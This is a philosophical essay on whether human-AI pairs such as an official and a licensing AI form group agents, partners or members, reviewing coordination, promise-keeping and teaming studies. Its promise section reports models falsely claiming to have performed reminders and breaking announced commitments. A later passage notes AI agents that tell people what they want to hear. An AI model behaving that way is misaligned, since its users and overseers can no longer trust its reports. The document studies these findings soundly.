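A general doubt about group agents also supports the instrument view. Porter allows that a national health regulator can respond to moral reasons when it approves a vaccine, and that its votes may give it control. But she thinks that saying the regulator *understands* what it is doing is "merely elliptical", or shorthand, for saying that people within it do. She concludes that only the individuals can be morally responsible. She also points out that people who hear that a corporation is to blame will want to know who made the decision and why.

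Kirk Ludwig offers a related account of what people do together. As Bratman explains in a review of Ludwig's work, "we painted the house" describes a single event of which several individuals are the agents. Ludwig tries to extend this account to talk about corporations and nation states. If he succeeds, a sentence with a company as its subject does not require any agent beyond the individuals involved.

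List and Pettit's examples raise a difficulty for this view. The licensing office can grant a licence that both the official and the AI system would refuse. If "the office understood that the plant deserved a licence" is shorthand for a claim about individuals, it is hard to say which individuals it refers to. The individualist should probably answer that nobody understood this, because nobody believed it. That answer is unsettling but coherent.

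Someone can reject group agents and still think that the official and the AI system act together, so rejecting group agents doesn't show that the AI system is an instrument. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, give a separate reason for leaving the AI system out. They begin with Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. A man sketching a robot can explain why he shaded it as he did. If an AI tool draws the robot's arm, he may be able to say only that the arm came out that way.

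People who act together also do things they can't fully explain. A sailor in a storm may not know why he is hauling a particular rope, but he can defer to the captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney argue that such deference requires an "other" who can give and accept reasons, and, following Sebastian Rödl, that the participants must be conscious of each other as conscious. In their view, an AI system has no consciousness, so the artist has nobody to defer to, and making the system better at modelling human minds would only improve the simulation.

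This excludes AI systems only if joint action requires consciousness, which is not one of Bratman's conditions, and only if AI systems lack it. Zhang and Varshney acknowledge that the claim about "otherness" needs stronger theoretical grounds. Their argument also creates a problem for the view that the human did everything. If the artist can't explain the shading and can't defer to anyone who can, then the shading isn't fully his intentional action either. He may still be responsible for it, as a handler is responsible for a bite he didn't intend.

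### Who is using whom

An instrument's activity serves its user's aim, and not the other way around. One way to tell which party is the instrument is to ask what would happen if either party's aim changed. When a passenger in a self-driving car decides to visit a friend instead, the car goes to the friend's house. But if the car heads there by itself, the passenger takes the wheel rather than starting to want to go there.

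Sometimes the instrument changes what its user wants. Suppose the car keeps proposing a coastal road, and after a month the passenger prefers it. Porter discusses a related worry from Bruno Latour and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who hold that technologies transform their users. She replies that influencing people is different from being responsible for what they do, that such systems do not intend to transform anyone, and that developers and regulators can weigh these effects in advance.

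This reply may settle who is responsible, but not who is using whom. If the manufacturer designed the proposals to take passengers past its advertisers, the car is the manufacturer's instrument as well as the passenger's, and the passenger is serving an aim that isn't theirs. Porter's account also assumes that people delegate voluntarily, though she expects that they may one day be unable to opt out. Tracing responsibility to a passenger's choice works less well if the car's earlier proposals produced that choice.

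In the reverse case, the AI system makes the plan and a human carries it out. Di Nucci mentions algorithms that assign tasks to employees. *Task delegation from AI to humans* draws on a literature review and exploratory interviews. It identifies tensions peculiar to this arrangement and calls for remedies beyond those economists usually propose when one party acts for another.

On the instrument view, a company that schedules a courier's work by algorithm is using the algorithm to direct the courier. The courier is still not an instrument like a police dog. If the schedule leads across a flooded road, the courier can see the danger, refuse to go, and deserve blame for going. Porter would trace responsibility for the schedule to the people who put the algorithm in charge, and she doubts that present systems could authorise anyone to act in their name. The instrument view is plausible here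 as long as somebody at the company sets the algorithm's aims and can change them, but it would be less plausible if the system had aims of its own. Köhler himself says that adults have less control over children than drivers have over automated cars, because children have goals that no adult gave them.

Tight coupling makes the direction harder to establish, even if the AI system has only the aims people gave it. While writing the manual, the engineer and the system each adjusted to the other from chapter to chapter. The direction seems clearer for the project as a whole, because the work would end if she gave up on the manual. But suppose she set out to write a guide for operators and, after months of drafts about faulty valves, now wants to persuade the company to rebuild the plant. She may have discovered a better aim, or the drafts may have led her to one she would otherwise have rejected.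 We can't tell which from the drafts alone, since each depends on the one before. There may still be a fact about whose aim the manual serves, even if it is hard to find.

### The licensing office

On the instrument view, the official is hard to count as the AI system's user, because the official can't overrule its finding on safety. The manager is more like the dog's handler, and the company that built the system is more like the trainer. So the official judged whether the legal conditions held, and the manager used the AI system to find out whether the plant was safe.

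Suppose the plant burns down because the official and the AI system made conflicting assumptions about solvent. Under Köhler's norms, the company should have told the manager what its system assumed, and the manager should have made sure that somebody compared the assumptions. If they failed to do so, they are responsible. If they took every reasonable precaution, Köhler may have to call the fire an accident. Porter would still ask the manager, the company and whoever approved the system to justify delegating, and she might blame them if they had only wanted to clear a backlog slightly faster.

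The instrument view is harder to apply if the official and the AI system are tightly coupled. The manager may then look only at the number of licences issued and have little idea what the office now treats as safe. The manager could test their control by tightening the safety standard and checking whether the findings change to match. If they don't, the manager has less control over the AI system than a handler has over a well-trained dog, though the manager may be just as responsible for using it.

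## Whether an AI system can be a partner or a member

Köhler denies that a supervised car is its passenger's partner, but he concedes that an AI system with the right architecture could meet Bratman's conditions. Such a system would have to keep a plan over time, adjust it to a partner's plan, and keep track of what the partner knows and is doing. Gilbert would also require the system to be bound by a commitment. In 2026, researchers tested AI systems on all of these requirements. In the coding experiments, each system's partner was another AI system, so the results apply only indirectly to work with people. A human partner might catch some of the systems' mistakes and introduce others.

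### Keeping a plan

An intention in Bratman's sense comes before the action, leaves open how to carry it out, and stays in place until the work is done. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for states with these three features inside a language model. They gave an open model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, 253 programming assignments of two to four steps each, with steps such as checking whether a list of words contains any palindromes. They then examined the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing.

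The output of 122 of these heads contained the next step. The researchers inserted it into a separate run of the same model, which had not seen the assignment, and asked what operation was under way. The answer at least partly matched the coming step more than 90 per cent of the time, even when they took the output three tokens (roughly, word fragments) before the code for that step began. When they inserted the output while the model was working on a program in a different language, it wrote the same step in that language in up to 96 per cent of cases. So the model had selected the next step before it began writing the code, without being committed to one way of writing it.

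The third feature is harder to establish. A model of this type can't simply hold an internal state while it writes hundreds of tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the assignment and comparing it with the code so far to work out what remains. Halfway through a step, they changed what the model's attention heads read from the assignment, and the model switched to a different step.

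Someone who works from a to-do list does much the same, and we would still say that this person has a plan. But on Bratman's account, people who intend to do something also tend not to reconsider it, and a plan that the model keeps working out afresh is only as stable as the text it reads. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models of this size don't reliably stick to a goal when they run into an obstacle. These plans also cover only a few lines of code, whereas the engineer's safety manual took six months.

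Developers store longer plans outside the model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents, which combine a language model with files that record beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent drafts a plan for the next day from its memories of the previous one and revises it as things happen. Such a file could last for months and is open to anyone with access, much as Otto's notebook is. If Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, keeping a plan in a file does not rule out having it.

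### Adjusting to a partner's plan

Suppose one programmer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants the option of sorting it in descending order, and each asks a different coding agent to make the change. The two requests are compatible, but if the agents rewrite the same line separately, their versions may not combine. For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of interacting tasks. In 85 of these pairs, both agents have to change the same code, and their changes clash unless they coordinate.

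On clashing tasks, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests 62 per cent of the time. Two such agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, did so 16 per cent of the time. Telling each that the other existed raised this to 26 per cent, though the increase may be due to chance. The best of four messaging arrangements reached 32 per cent. When each agent also received the other's request word for word, the figure rose to 56 per cent.

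That last result suggests that the agents can fit their work to a partner's once they know exactly what the partner needs, but are bad at finding this out. The evidence is not conclusive, because an agent that can see both requests may just do both jobs, which is more like working alone.

In some runs the agents agreed on a correct design but still failed, because each left the merging to the other or because one changed the quotation marks in lines the other was editing. Bratman's conditions require partners to intend that their subplans mesh, but not to succeed, so two cooks can make a sauce together even if they ruin it. These failures therefore show less about whether the agents met the conditions than the scores suggest.

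Another result does count against partnership. When the agents took turns, the second overwrote the first agent's work in 30 per cent of handovers if it could see who had changed what, compared with 15 per cent if it saw only the current code. Transcripts suggest that it often compared the first agent's changes with its own request and replaced them as mistaken attempts, even though they were evidence of another party's aim.

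### Knowing what the partner knows

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this ability with 652 coding tasks. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program. They could message each other but not see each other's work. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

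The researchers read 50 failed runs and attributed 42 per cent of the failures to wrong expectations, meaning that one agent had clearly explained what it was doing but the other carried on as if it weren't doing it. In one case, an agent said it would use a function its partner was writing, and the partner told it exactly where the code would go, but the first agent then worked as though that code would never exist. Broken promises accounted for another 32 per cent, and poor communication, such as unanswered questions, for 26 per cent.

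Fifty runs is a small sample, and assigning causes took judgement. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, since developers teach models to distrust claims they cannot check, but an agent that cannot see its partner's work has to accept some such claims. They also saw occasional successes in which the agents divided the work and each confirmed the division, or one proposed two complete plans and the other chose. The agents therefore seem able to coordinate, but not reliably. On Pacherie's lighter account, which requires partners only to reason about what is best for the team, wrong expectations would matter less.

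### Keeping and releasing promises

A team's chat assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final. A colleague later tells it not to book the room. Only Alice can release the assistant from its promise, unless she or the operator's policy authorizes someone else to do so. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran six models through 1,440 scripted episodes of this kind.

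Without a stated policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of the episodes in which a colleague directly cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, tended to make the opposite mistake. After Alice herself cancelled, it still carried out the promise 69 per cent of the time, typically acknowledging her message and then booking the room a few turns later. Adding a paragraph explaining who may cancel raised the share of episodes that gpt-6.1-sol handled entirely correctly from 50 to 81 per cent. The paragraph didn't correct the smaller model's mistake, but having the agent keep a list of its open commitments eliminated that mistake in four of the five models tested.

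The larger models could therefore follow the rules about releasing a promise once somebody stated them. However, the researchers had written the promise into the conversation, so the models had not chosen to make it. Such a promise is also not a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, because Alice can cancel it alone.

A chatbot that runs only when its user writes cannot keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow". In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services to models that had no means of providing them and no information about their limits. Four small open models promised the service, or claimed to have already provided it, in 45.9 per cent of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent, though it also graded the replies, including its own. When the models did have a suitable tool, all of them sometimes made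 the promise without using it.

Other experiments have produced more alarming numbers, but these deserve less weight. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, report that nine models departed from announced moves in 56.6 per cent of game scenarios, but the researchers had assigned those announcements to the models. In a later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements, and the rate of departure ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6 per cent for Llama-4-Maverick in another. These announcements carried no penalty and were not binding. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off.

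The later study's result about mixed groups is more relevant to Gilbert. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding, and the resulting payoff differences lasted through all ten rounds. If one party means "I'll do it" as a commitment and the other means it as a forecast, they may not have expressed the shared readiness that a joint commitment requires.

### What behaviour can settle

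Functionalists hold that a state is an intention if it leads to action, guides the choice of means and rules out conflicting plans. On this view, a state inside a coding agent that did all of these things would be an intention, so these experiments bear directly on whether AI systems have intentions. Functionalists also have reason to look inside the system, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did, because similar behaviour can come from differently organised states.

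Searle would not accept this, because he thinks mental states are biological. Fourie describes a related distinction from Manuel Velasquez's work on corporations. A person has intrinsic intentionality, which comes from having a conscious mind where beliefs and purposes literally reside, while a corporation has only "as-if" intentionality, which people ascribe to it by analogy or by legal decree. Anyone who applies this distinction to AI systems can accept every result above, or even a perfect score, and still conclude that the systems only behave as if they had intentions.

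Gilbert's reason concerns what the parties owe each other, not biology. How often an AI system keeps its promises doesn't show whether a commitment binds it, because a lift that always comes when called owes nobody anything, and a person who breaks a promise was still bound by it. Even an assistant that never confused Alice with her colleagues might only be keeping accurate records, as a library's computer does when it tracks who has borrowed which book. Gilbert's test is whether Alice would be entitled to rebuke the assistant itself, and not just its maker, if it let her down. If Köhler is right that only agents capable of moral responsibility can have such obligations, getting better at booking rooms would not be enough for the assistant to have them.

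### From driverless cars to coding agents

Köhler objected that the car would drive to the same address with nobody in it. More autonomy wouldn't answer this objection. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and a car could improve on all four without acquiring any aim that involves its passenger.

The coding agents differ in this respect, because each had to get its own feature working in the program that combined both agents' work, so what its partner did was part of the problem. They proposed plans, asked questions and divided up lines of code. Some systems also come closer to Bratman's condition that each partner keeps the intention only if the other does. In the promise experiment, Qwen3.5-9B often carried on after Alice had lost interest, but gpt-6.1-sol never carried on after she cancelled directly.

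People still set these systems' goals. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that present AI agents mostly choose only sub-goals and plans for final goals such as a passenger's destination or an engineer's coding task. On Shapiro's theory, this doesn't rule out partnership, since people who act under orders can act together. A functionalist who follows Bratman should therefore say that some current agents come much closer to partnership than the cars did, and that on short tasks a few human-AI pairs may already qualify, though the AI agents are poor partners. The AI system in the licensing office, as first described, doesn't qualify because it never adjusts to the official.

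### Several capacities under one word

An AI system that fails as a partner could still be a member of a group, because partnership is a relation between agents, while membership is a place in an organisation. Two friends on a walk are partners without belonging to any group agent, and a conscript may belong to an army without caring whether it wins.

The word "agent" obscures this because it covers several abilities, and a system can have some without the others. Chai and Railton list seven: representing one's surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, choosing among them, planning and monitoring one's progress, learning from the results, and doing all this without outside control. They treat joint planning and theory of mind as further abilities. A robot vacuum cleaner has several of the seven but can't plan jointly and has no theory of mind. The coding agents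 plan well enough to do most jobs alone, but do much worse when they have to keep track of a partner.

Fourie distinguishes moral agency, which depends on inner motives, from legal agency, which is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties. An entity can have legal standing without legal agency, as a newborn does, who has rights but cannot sign a contract. A corporation is a conventional legal agent, but philosophers dispute whether it is a moral one. Fourie considers legal agency for an individual AI system controversial but conceivable, and thinks it unlikely that any AI technology qualifies as a moral agent.

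*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises a symposium in Montreal at which the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished three capacities: pursuing goals, acting on beliefs and intentions, and reflecting on one's beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. He advised asking which capacity matters for the question at hand rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents. A partner needs intentions on Bratman's account, and something close to reflection on reasons on Gilbert's, if Köhler reads her correctly. A member may need less than either account requires of a partner.

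### Membership by role

The philosopher Dylan Brown proposes, in work still in progress, that an AI system without consciousness or intentions can be a member of a group if it occupies an "agential role". An agential role carries the power to create or change institutional facts, such as the fact that an applicant holds a licence, in a way that counts as the group's own decision or commitment. On this account, people can be members by holding institutional roles.

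Brown wants to avoid counting everything that helps a group function as a member, since a court's members would then include its printers and heating system. Brown also wants to avoid requiring members to have conscious minds, because a company that gradually handed its decisions to AI systems would then end up with almost no members, even though it still signed contracts and refused loans. Brown's reason for counting the AI systems as members is that they do the job that made the employees members. Storrs-Fox's comparison with right-handed employees lacked such a reason.

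In the licensing office, the AI system's finding on Q is the office's finding, and the official cannot overrule it, so the AI system is a member by Brown's test. A pressure sensor at the plant is not a member, even if its reading determines the result, because no rule makes the reading a decision of the office. The AI system would stop being a member if the office changed the rule so that the system only advised the official.

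If an overworked official signs whatever the AI system returns, the system settles every case though nobody has given it the power to do so. On a strict reading, it is therefore not a member. Looking at practice instead of the written rules would include it, but the test would then depend on influence, which threatened to count the sensor as a member too.

Requiring only that a member have a role also seems to count too many things as members. Some electoral laws settle a tied vote by drawing lots, which gives the lot the power to determine who holds office, but nobody thinks the lot is a member of the electoral commission. The same is true of a fixed formula whose score the licensing office must accept as its finding on safety. Brown could exclude both by adding that a member must be an agent in List and Pettit's undemanding sense. The office's AI system could meet that condition without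 intending anything together with the official.

If Brown's test is right, the AI system can belong to the office without being the official's partner. This supports the group-agent answer, which would otherwise require AI systems that share intentions with people. But having members doesn't show that an organisation is an agent, since a chess club also has members and can make official decisions while doing little to keep its judgements consistent. The office as first described never compares its findings, so the AI system may be a full member of an organisation that isn't yet an agent.

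## What experiments and workplaces show about human-AI pairs working as a unit

Observation can partly settle whether an official and an AI system work as a unit. If they do, their joint results, memory or judgements should differ from those of the stronger of the two alone.

The four answers to the question of who acted lead to different expectations. If the pair is a group agent, it should hold judgements that neither part holds, act on them in later cases, and repair them when they conflict. If it is one thinking system, its memory should depend on how people have arranged its parts as well as on how good those parts are, as a cockpit's memory depends on where the crew puts the cards and markers. If the official and the AI system are two agents acting together, each should adjust to what it takes the other to be doing, and the work should suffer when either misjudges the other. If the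 AI system is an instrument, the outcome should reflect its user's aims.

Most experiments measure how well the pair performs, and a good score is compatible with all four answers. An astronomer with a telescope finds moons that neither could find alone, but nobody infers that the two have formed an agent. A bad score doesn't rule out group agency either. A board of directors may make worse decisions than its best member would have made alone and still stick to a policy for years, notice that two of its resolutions conflict, and withdraw one. Performance is still worth measuring, because if a pair's results always matched those of its better member, there would be little reason to talk about the pair.

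### How well pairs perform

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of earlier experiments to test for augmentation, where a human with an AI system does better than a human alone, and synergy, where the combination does better than both the human alone and the AI system alone. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), their analysis covered 106 studies and 370 measured differences. On average, they found augmentation but no synergy. The combinations beat unaided humans by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever party was better alone.

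Most of the AI systems in those studies were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, self-updating meta-analysis, has since found the same pattern in many more results. Across 1,955 measured differences, people with AI systems outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person to the 70th percentile of unaided people. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI system working alone. In these, the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The margin of error runs from 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the 2024 figure, so the shortfall has not clearly grown. The results also vary far more between studies than chance would explain, so the averages do not reliably predict how any particular pair will perform.

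*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports that, in the 2024 analysis, collaboration was more useful when the human was already better than the AI system. When the AI system was better, involving a human often made results worse. For example, people accept wrong recommendations because the system seems authoritative, or reject correct ones because they don't understand them.

The average pair therefore passes the test of performing differently from its stronger part, but only because it performs worse. Advocates of the group-agent answer will want stronger evidence than that.

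Some pairs do achieve synergy. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of managing stock, in which a conventional optimisation algorithm passed its recommendation to a person, to a language model, or to a language model that then advised a person. Averaged over three patterns of demand, the arrangement with both the model and the person scored 0.534, about 10 per cent higher than the better of the other two (0.484), and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the person came last in the chain, so Köhler could describe the result as a person making good use of a better instrument.

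Medical studies show that the same human-AI pair can produce both gains and losses. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) measured how often physicians corrected a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI system's suggestions and how often they abandoned a correct one, and found cases of both. The suggestions helped most with the rarest diseases, which physicians found hardest to diagnose alone. These measures track an individual physician's diagnosis before and after advice, so they don't show whether the physician and the AI system formed a judgment as a unit.

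### Why averaging helps

Combining two judgements can improve accuracy even if the two parties never communicate. Suppose a plant holds 60 tonnes of solvent. The official and the AI system each give an estimate that is either 10 tonnes too high or 10 tonnes too low, with equal probability, and their errors are independent. A clerk who knows nothing about solvent averages the two figures. Half the time, one estimate is too high and the other too low, so the average is right. The rest of the time, both err in the same direction and the average is off by 10 tonnes. Averaging therefore cuts the average error from 10 tonnes to 5.

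When the estimates are 50 and 70, the clerk writes down their average, 60, a figure that neither the official nor the AI system gave. Averaging alone makes the office's figure more accurate than either estimate, without anyone reconsidering anything.

The benefit depends on the two making different errors. If the AI system had learned to estimate from the official's old reports, both might always err in the same direction, and the average would be 10 tonnes out every time. It also helps if they are about equally good. If the official is usually 40 tonnes out and the AI system only 10, a simple average is out by 15 tonnes when they err in opposite directions and 25 when they err in the same direction, which averages 20. That is half the official's error but twice the AI system's, which is the pattern in the meta-analyses. Giving the AI system's figure 16 times as much weight as the official's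 would reduce the typical error to about 9.4 tonnes, slightly better than the AI system alone, but the clerk would have to know how reliable each of them was to choose that weighting.

If three people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is correct with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which people working without AI were right 67.8 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, the formula predicts that the majority will be right 75.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers combined people's actual answers into simulated committees, the majority was right only 70.5 per cent of the time, because people tended to make the same mistakes. In this experiment, AI assistance during the task made people more accurate and their remaining errors more varied, so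 voting helped them more, although one might expect people who consult the same AI system to make more of the same mistakes.

Averaging also works without people. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) merged the ranked diagnoses of three language models. The right diagnosis was among the merged list's top five in 75.3 per cent of cases, compared with 59.0 per cent for the average single model. The gain remained when the researchers left out GPT-4, the best of the models. Few people would conclude that the models together formed an additional agent.

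Averaging probably also explains a prominent finding about doctors and AI. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues studied diagnoses of written patient cases. As Hemmatian and colleagues describe the result, humans and AI systems together outperformed either alone when their errors differed.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for keeping the person's and the AI system's judgements independent and combining them afterwards, instead of showing people the AI system's advice. In one of its datasets, 21 endoscopists each judged 504 video clips of growths in the colon, first without the AI system's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Researchers can therefore combine a doctor's first, independent answer with the AI system's. If combining independent answers works better than giving advice, pairs do best when the person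 and the AI system don't interact, which is when the case for calling them a unit is weakest.

### How the two sides read each other

When an engineer and an AI system write a manual together, neither produces a finished manual that could be averaged with the other's, so averaging doesn't explain their work. Researchers study this kind of work by looking at how team members keep track of the task and of one another. A central idea is the shared mental model, a picture of the task and of everyone's role that is similar enough across members for each to anticipate the others. Teammates with similar models can coordinate while saying very little. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that a shared mental model affects what members notice, how they interpret it and what they expect to happen next.

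Two pilots have a shared mental model if each separately has roughly the right picture, so the model doesn't have to belong to the team as a whole. Finding such a model in a human-AI pair would therefore be better evidence that two agents are acting together than that they form one agent.

An AI system can also help a team keep track of who knows what. Hemmatian and colleagues expect this to benefit large or scattered teams, but warn that in small ones it may displace the members' own transactive memory. An official who always asks the AI system which colleague understands pressure vessels may never learn the answer, and won't know whom to ask if the system is wrong.

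Hemmatian and colleagues attribute much of what looks like poor coordination in human-AI teams to each side misreading the other. People tend to assume a fluent chatbot has the understanding and background knowledge they would expect from a person, so they leave things out, trust the system to fill the gaps, and often get poor results. Spelling everything out and checking frequently works better, though it would be tiresome between human colleagues. The AI system infers what people want from statistical patterns and can get it wrong. On this account, each side needs a better understanding of the other, and making either more intelligent won't solve the problem.

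The two-agents answer predicts trouble of this kind. But people also misread tools, such as satnavs, so human errors fit the instrument answer equally well. Errors by the AI are stronger evidence for the two-agents answer if the system was tracking what its partner wanted and got it wrong. Hemmatian and colleagues review other people's research, much of it from small, short laboratory studies, and they present many of their claims about mixed teams as conjectures to test.

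Their review also describes effects that appear in groups but not in their individual members. In one experiment, populations of language models developed a strong shared bias although each model was unbiased on its own. In another, people and AI systems took turns building on earlier work, and the mixed groups kept their ideas varied for longer than AI-only groups did. The populations of models don't meet Pettit's standard for group agents, which must have judgements that they act on and revise, because they did nothing to maintain or correct their bias.

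Revision takes time, but researchers have seldom studied teams for long. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers published between 2007 and 2024. Most concerned roles, coordination and shared mental models, and few looked at how a team forms or improves over the long term. Long studies would have to deal with updates, which Lou and colleagues say can change how an AI system behaves without its partner noticing. They argue that a human and an AI system may share an understanding of their task while the human is losing effective oversight. Their argument is theoretical, but it suggests that a single test of shared understanding could give false reassurance.

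### Feeling like a team

People who do something together often have a sense of joint agency, the feeling that "we" did it. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about a closely related experience, the perception of being a team. Its nine statements cover the team as a whole, one's own contribution and the partner's contribution, and people rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

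In one of their studies, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. Each student played two games with another person, two with a program whose rules came from the way humans play, and two with a program that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one. The students found out what kind of partner they had had only after the games, just before filling in the questionnaire. Their average ratings were:

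| | Human | Rule-based program | Program that learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| One's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The overall difference between the human and the rule-based program was small enough to be due to chance. So people can feel almost as much part of a team with a rule-based program as with a person, even when they know it is a program.

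However, the feeling is not evidence of a group agent, because only the human player has it. The player would feel the same if the program had no aims, just as Searle's man can sincerely think he is helping to push a car when nobody else is there. A group agent can also exist without the feeling, as when a company has policies even though a bored clerk there feels no bond with it.

The questionnaire is another reason for caution. The students rated their own contribution about equally highly with every partner, so that part of the score may mostly reflect how cooperative they think they are. Attig and colleagues have also not yet compared the scores with how well teams perform. In another study, they surveyed 133 drivers about Tesla's trip planner but left out the questions about being a team because they judged that the planner doesn't have enough agency. Because they decide whether something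 could be a teammate before using the scale, a high score cannot settle whether it is one.

### Different kinds of team

It would be easier to generalise from these experiments if they all studied the same kind of team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 54 experiments from 53 papers on "human-AI teaming" and found five main types:

| Type | Experiments | How the team works |
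|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | An AI system advises one person, who makes the final decision |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members have different roles and share the lead |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | A pair with different roles works back and forth, with one in charge |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | A pair does the same job and shares the lead |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead |

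The other 12 experiments did not fit any of these types. In the largest group, the human could usually have done the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how the AI system is more than a tool. A third of the experiments on human-AI "teams" therefore used the arrangement that best fits the instrument answer.

Tighter coupling is more common in the smaller groups. In one forced-dependency experiment, a human and an AI system ran a kitchen in the video game *Overcooked*. Each could do only some of the steps, such as chopping or frying, so neither could deliver a meal alone. They depended on each other only for as long as the game lasted, and the human gave the orders.

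Hughes and Habli found no experiment in which team members contributed separately without interacting, and none in which someone outside the team led it. The licensing office as first described has both features, because the official and the AI system work separately under a rule that the manager administers. The experiments therefore don't cover the case that most clearly produces a conclusion neither member would accept. Most of them used games or simulations, and none took place in ordinary offices or hospitals. Hughes and Habli classified teams as long-term by judging how long such a task would last in real life.

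The experiments also mostly put people in charge. Hughes and Habli found 20 experiments in which humans managed others and only two in which AI systems did. In a workplace, an AI system might instead lead a research project while a human supervises it.

Knowing that the system leads the project wouldn't show whether it and its supervisor work as a unit. If the supervisor signs whatever the system produces, calling them a pair adds nothing, as with the overworked official. It would look much more like a group correcting itself if the supervisor rejected a result, the system found a mistake in the supervisor's reasons, and they ended up changing a policy both had been following.

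### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether a pair can hold a judgement that neither member holds and correct it when it is wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) comes close in one respect, noting that when a question has several possible answers, a human-AI team may choose one that neither party first proposed. However, the human may have been persuaded of that answer during the discussion, in which case it is the human's own opinion and an observer doesn't need to attribute it to the pair.

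A better test would have pairs process licence applications for several months. In each pair, the official would see the legal papers and the AI system would see the engineering data. Together, they would record their findings and the policies they adopted, such as treating plants with outdoor tanks as low-risk. Researchers would occasionally ask them separately what each thought of those policies. They could question a copy of the AI system, so that the working system would be unaffected. Questioning the official is harder, because it may prompt an opinion that the official didn't have before. To avoid this, the researchers could question some officials only at the end.

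They would first look for policies that the pair followed but neither member accepted. They would then submit new applications to see whether the pair kept applying those policies even when both members would privately have decided otherwise. Finally, they would plant conflicts between findings, like the earlier one over solvent, and record whether the pair noticed each conflict, which finding it gave up, and whether it changed its later decisions to match.

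To interpret the results, the researchers would need to compare the pair with one official working alone with all the papers, one AI system doing the same, and a simple program that combines the separate findings by a fixed rule. If the program did as well as the pair, the office would be no more of an agent than the program. If the official noticed and repaired every conflict, the AI system would look like a tool. The case for group agency would be strongest if the repairs depended on both members and the policies outlasted either of them. The researchers could test this by replacing the official halfway through. A printed rulebook would also outlast the official, so the new pair would have to keep revising the policies as well as following them.

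Some of the planted conflicts should be ones the official is inclined to settle wrongly. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, warn that AI agents may give way in disagreements and tell people what they want to hear. An AI system that accepted every repair the official proposed would add nothing to the official's judgement. The manager would also have to let the pair settle the conflicts.

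## Whether one group agent means that neither part has control

Suppose that the official and the AI system really do form one agent. It may then seem that control over the licence has left both of them. Written out as an argument, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The official and the AI system form one agent, and that agent decided on the licence.
2. An agent controls its own acts.
3. So the pair controlled whether the applicant got the licence.
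4. So neither the official nor the AI system controlled it.

The third line follows from the first two, but the fourth follows from the third only with the extra premise that a group's members don't control what the group controls.

A company can be a group agent even though one of its members has control. Imagine a woman who owns 60 per cent of the voting shares in a haulage company and can therefore replace its directors. The company has its own contracts, accounts and policies, and on most days she has nothing to do with them. But if she wants it to stop carrying explosives, it will stop, so she and the company both control what its lorries carry.

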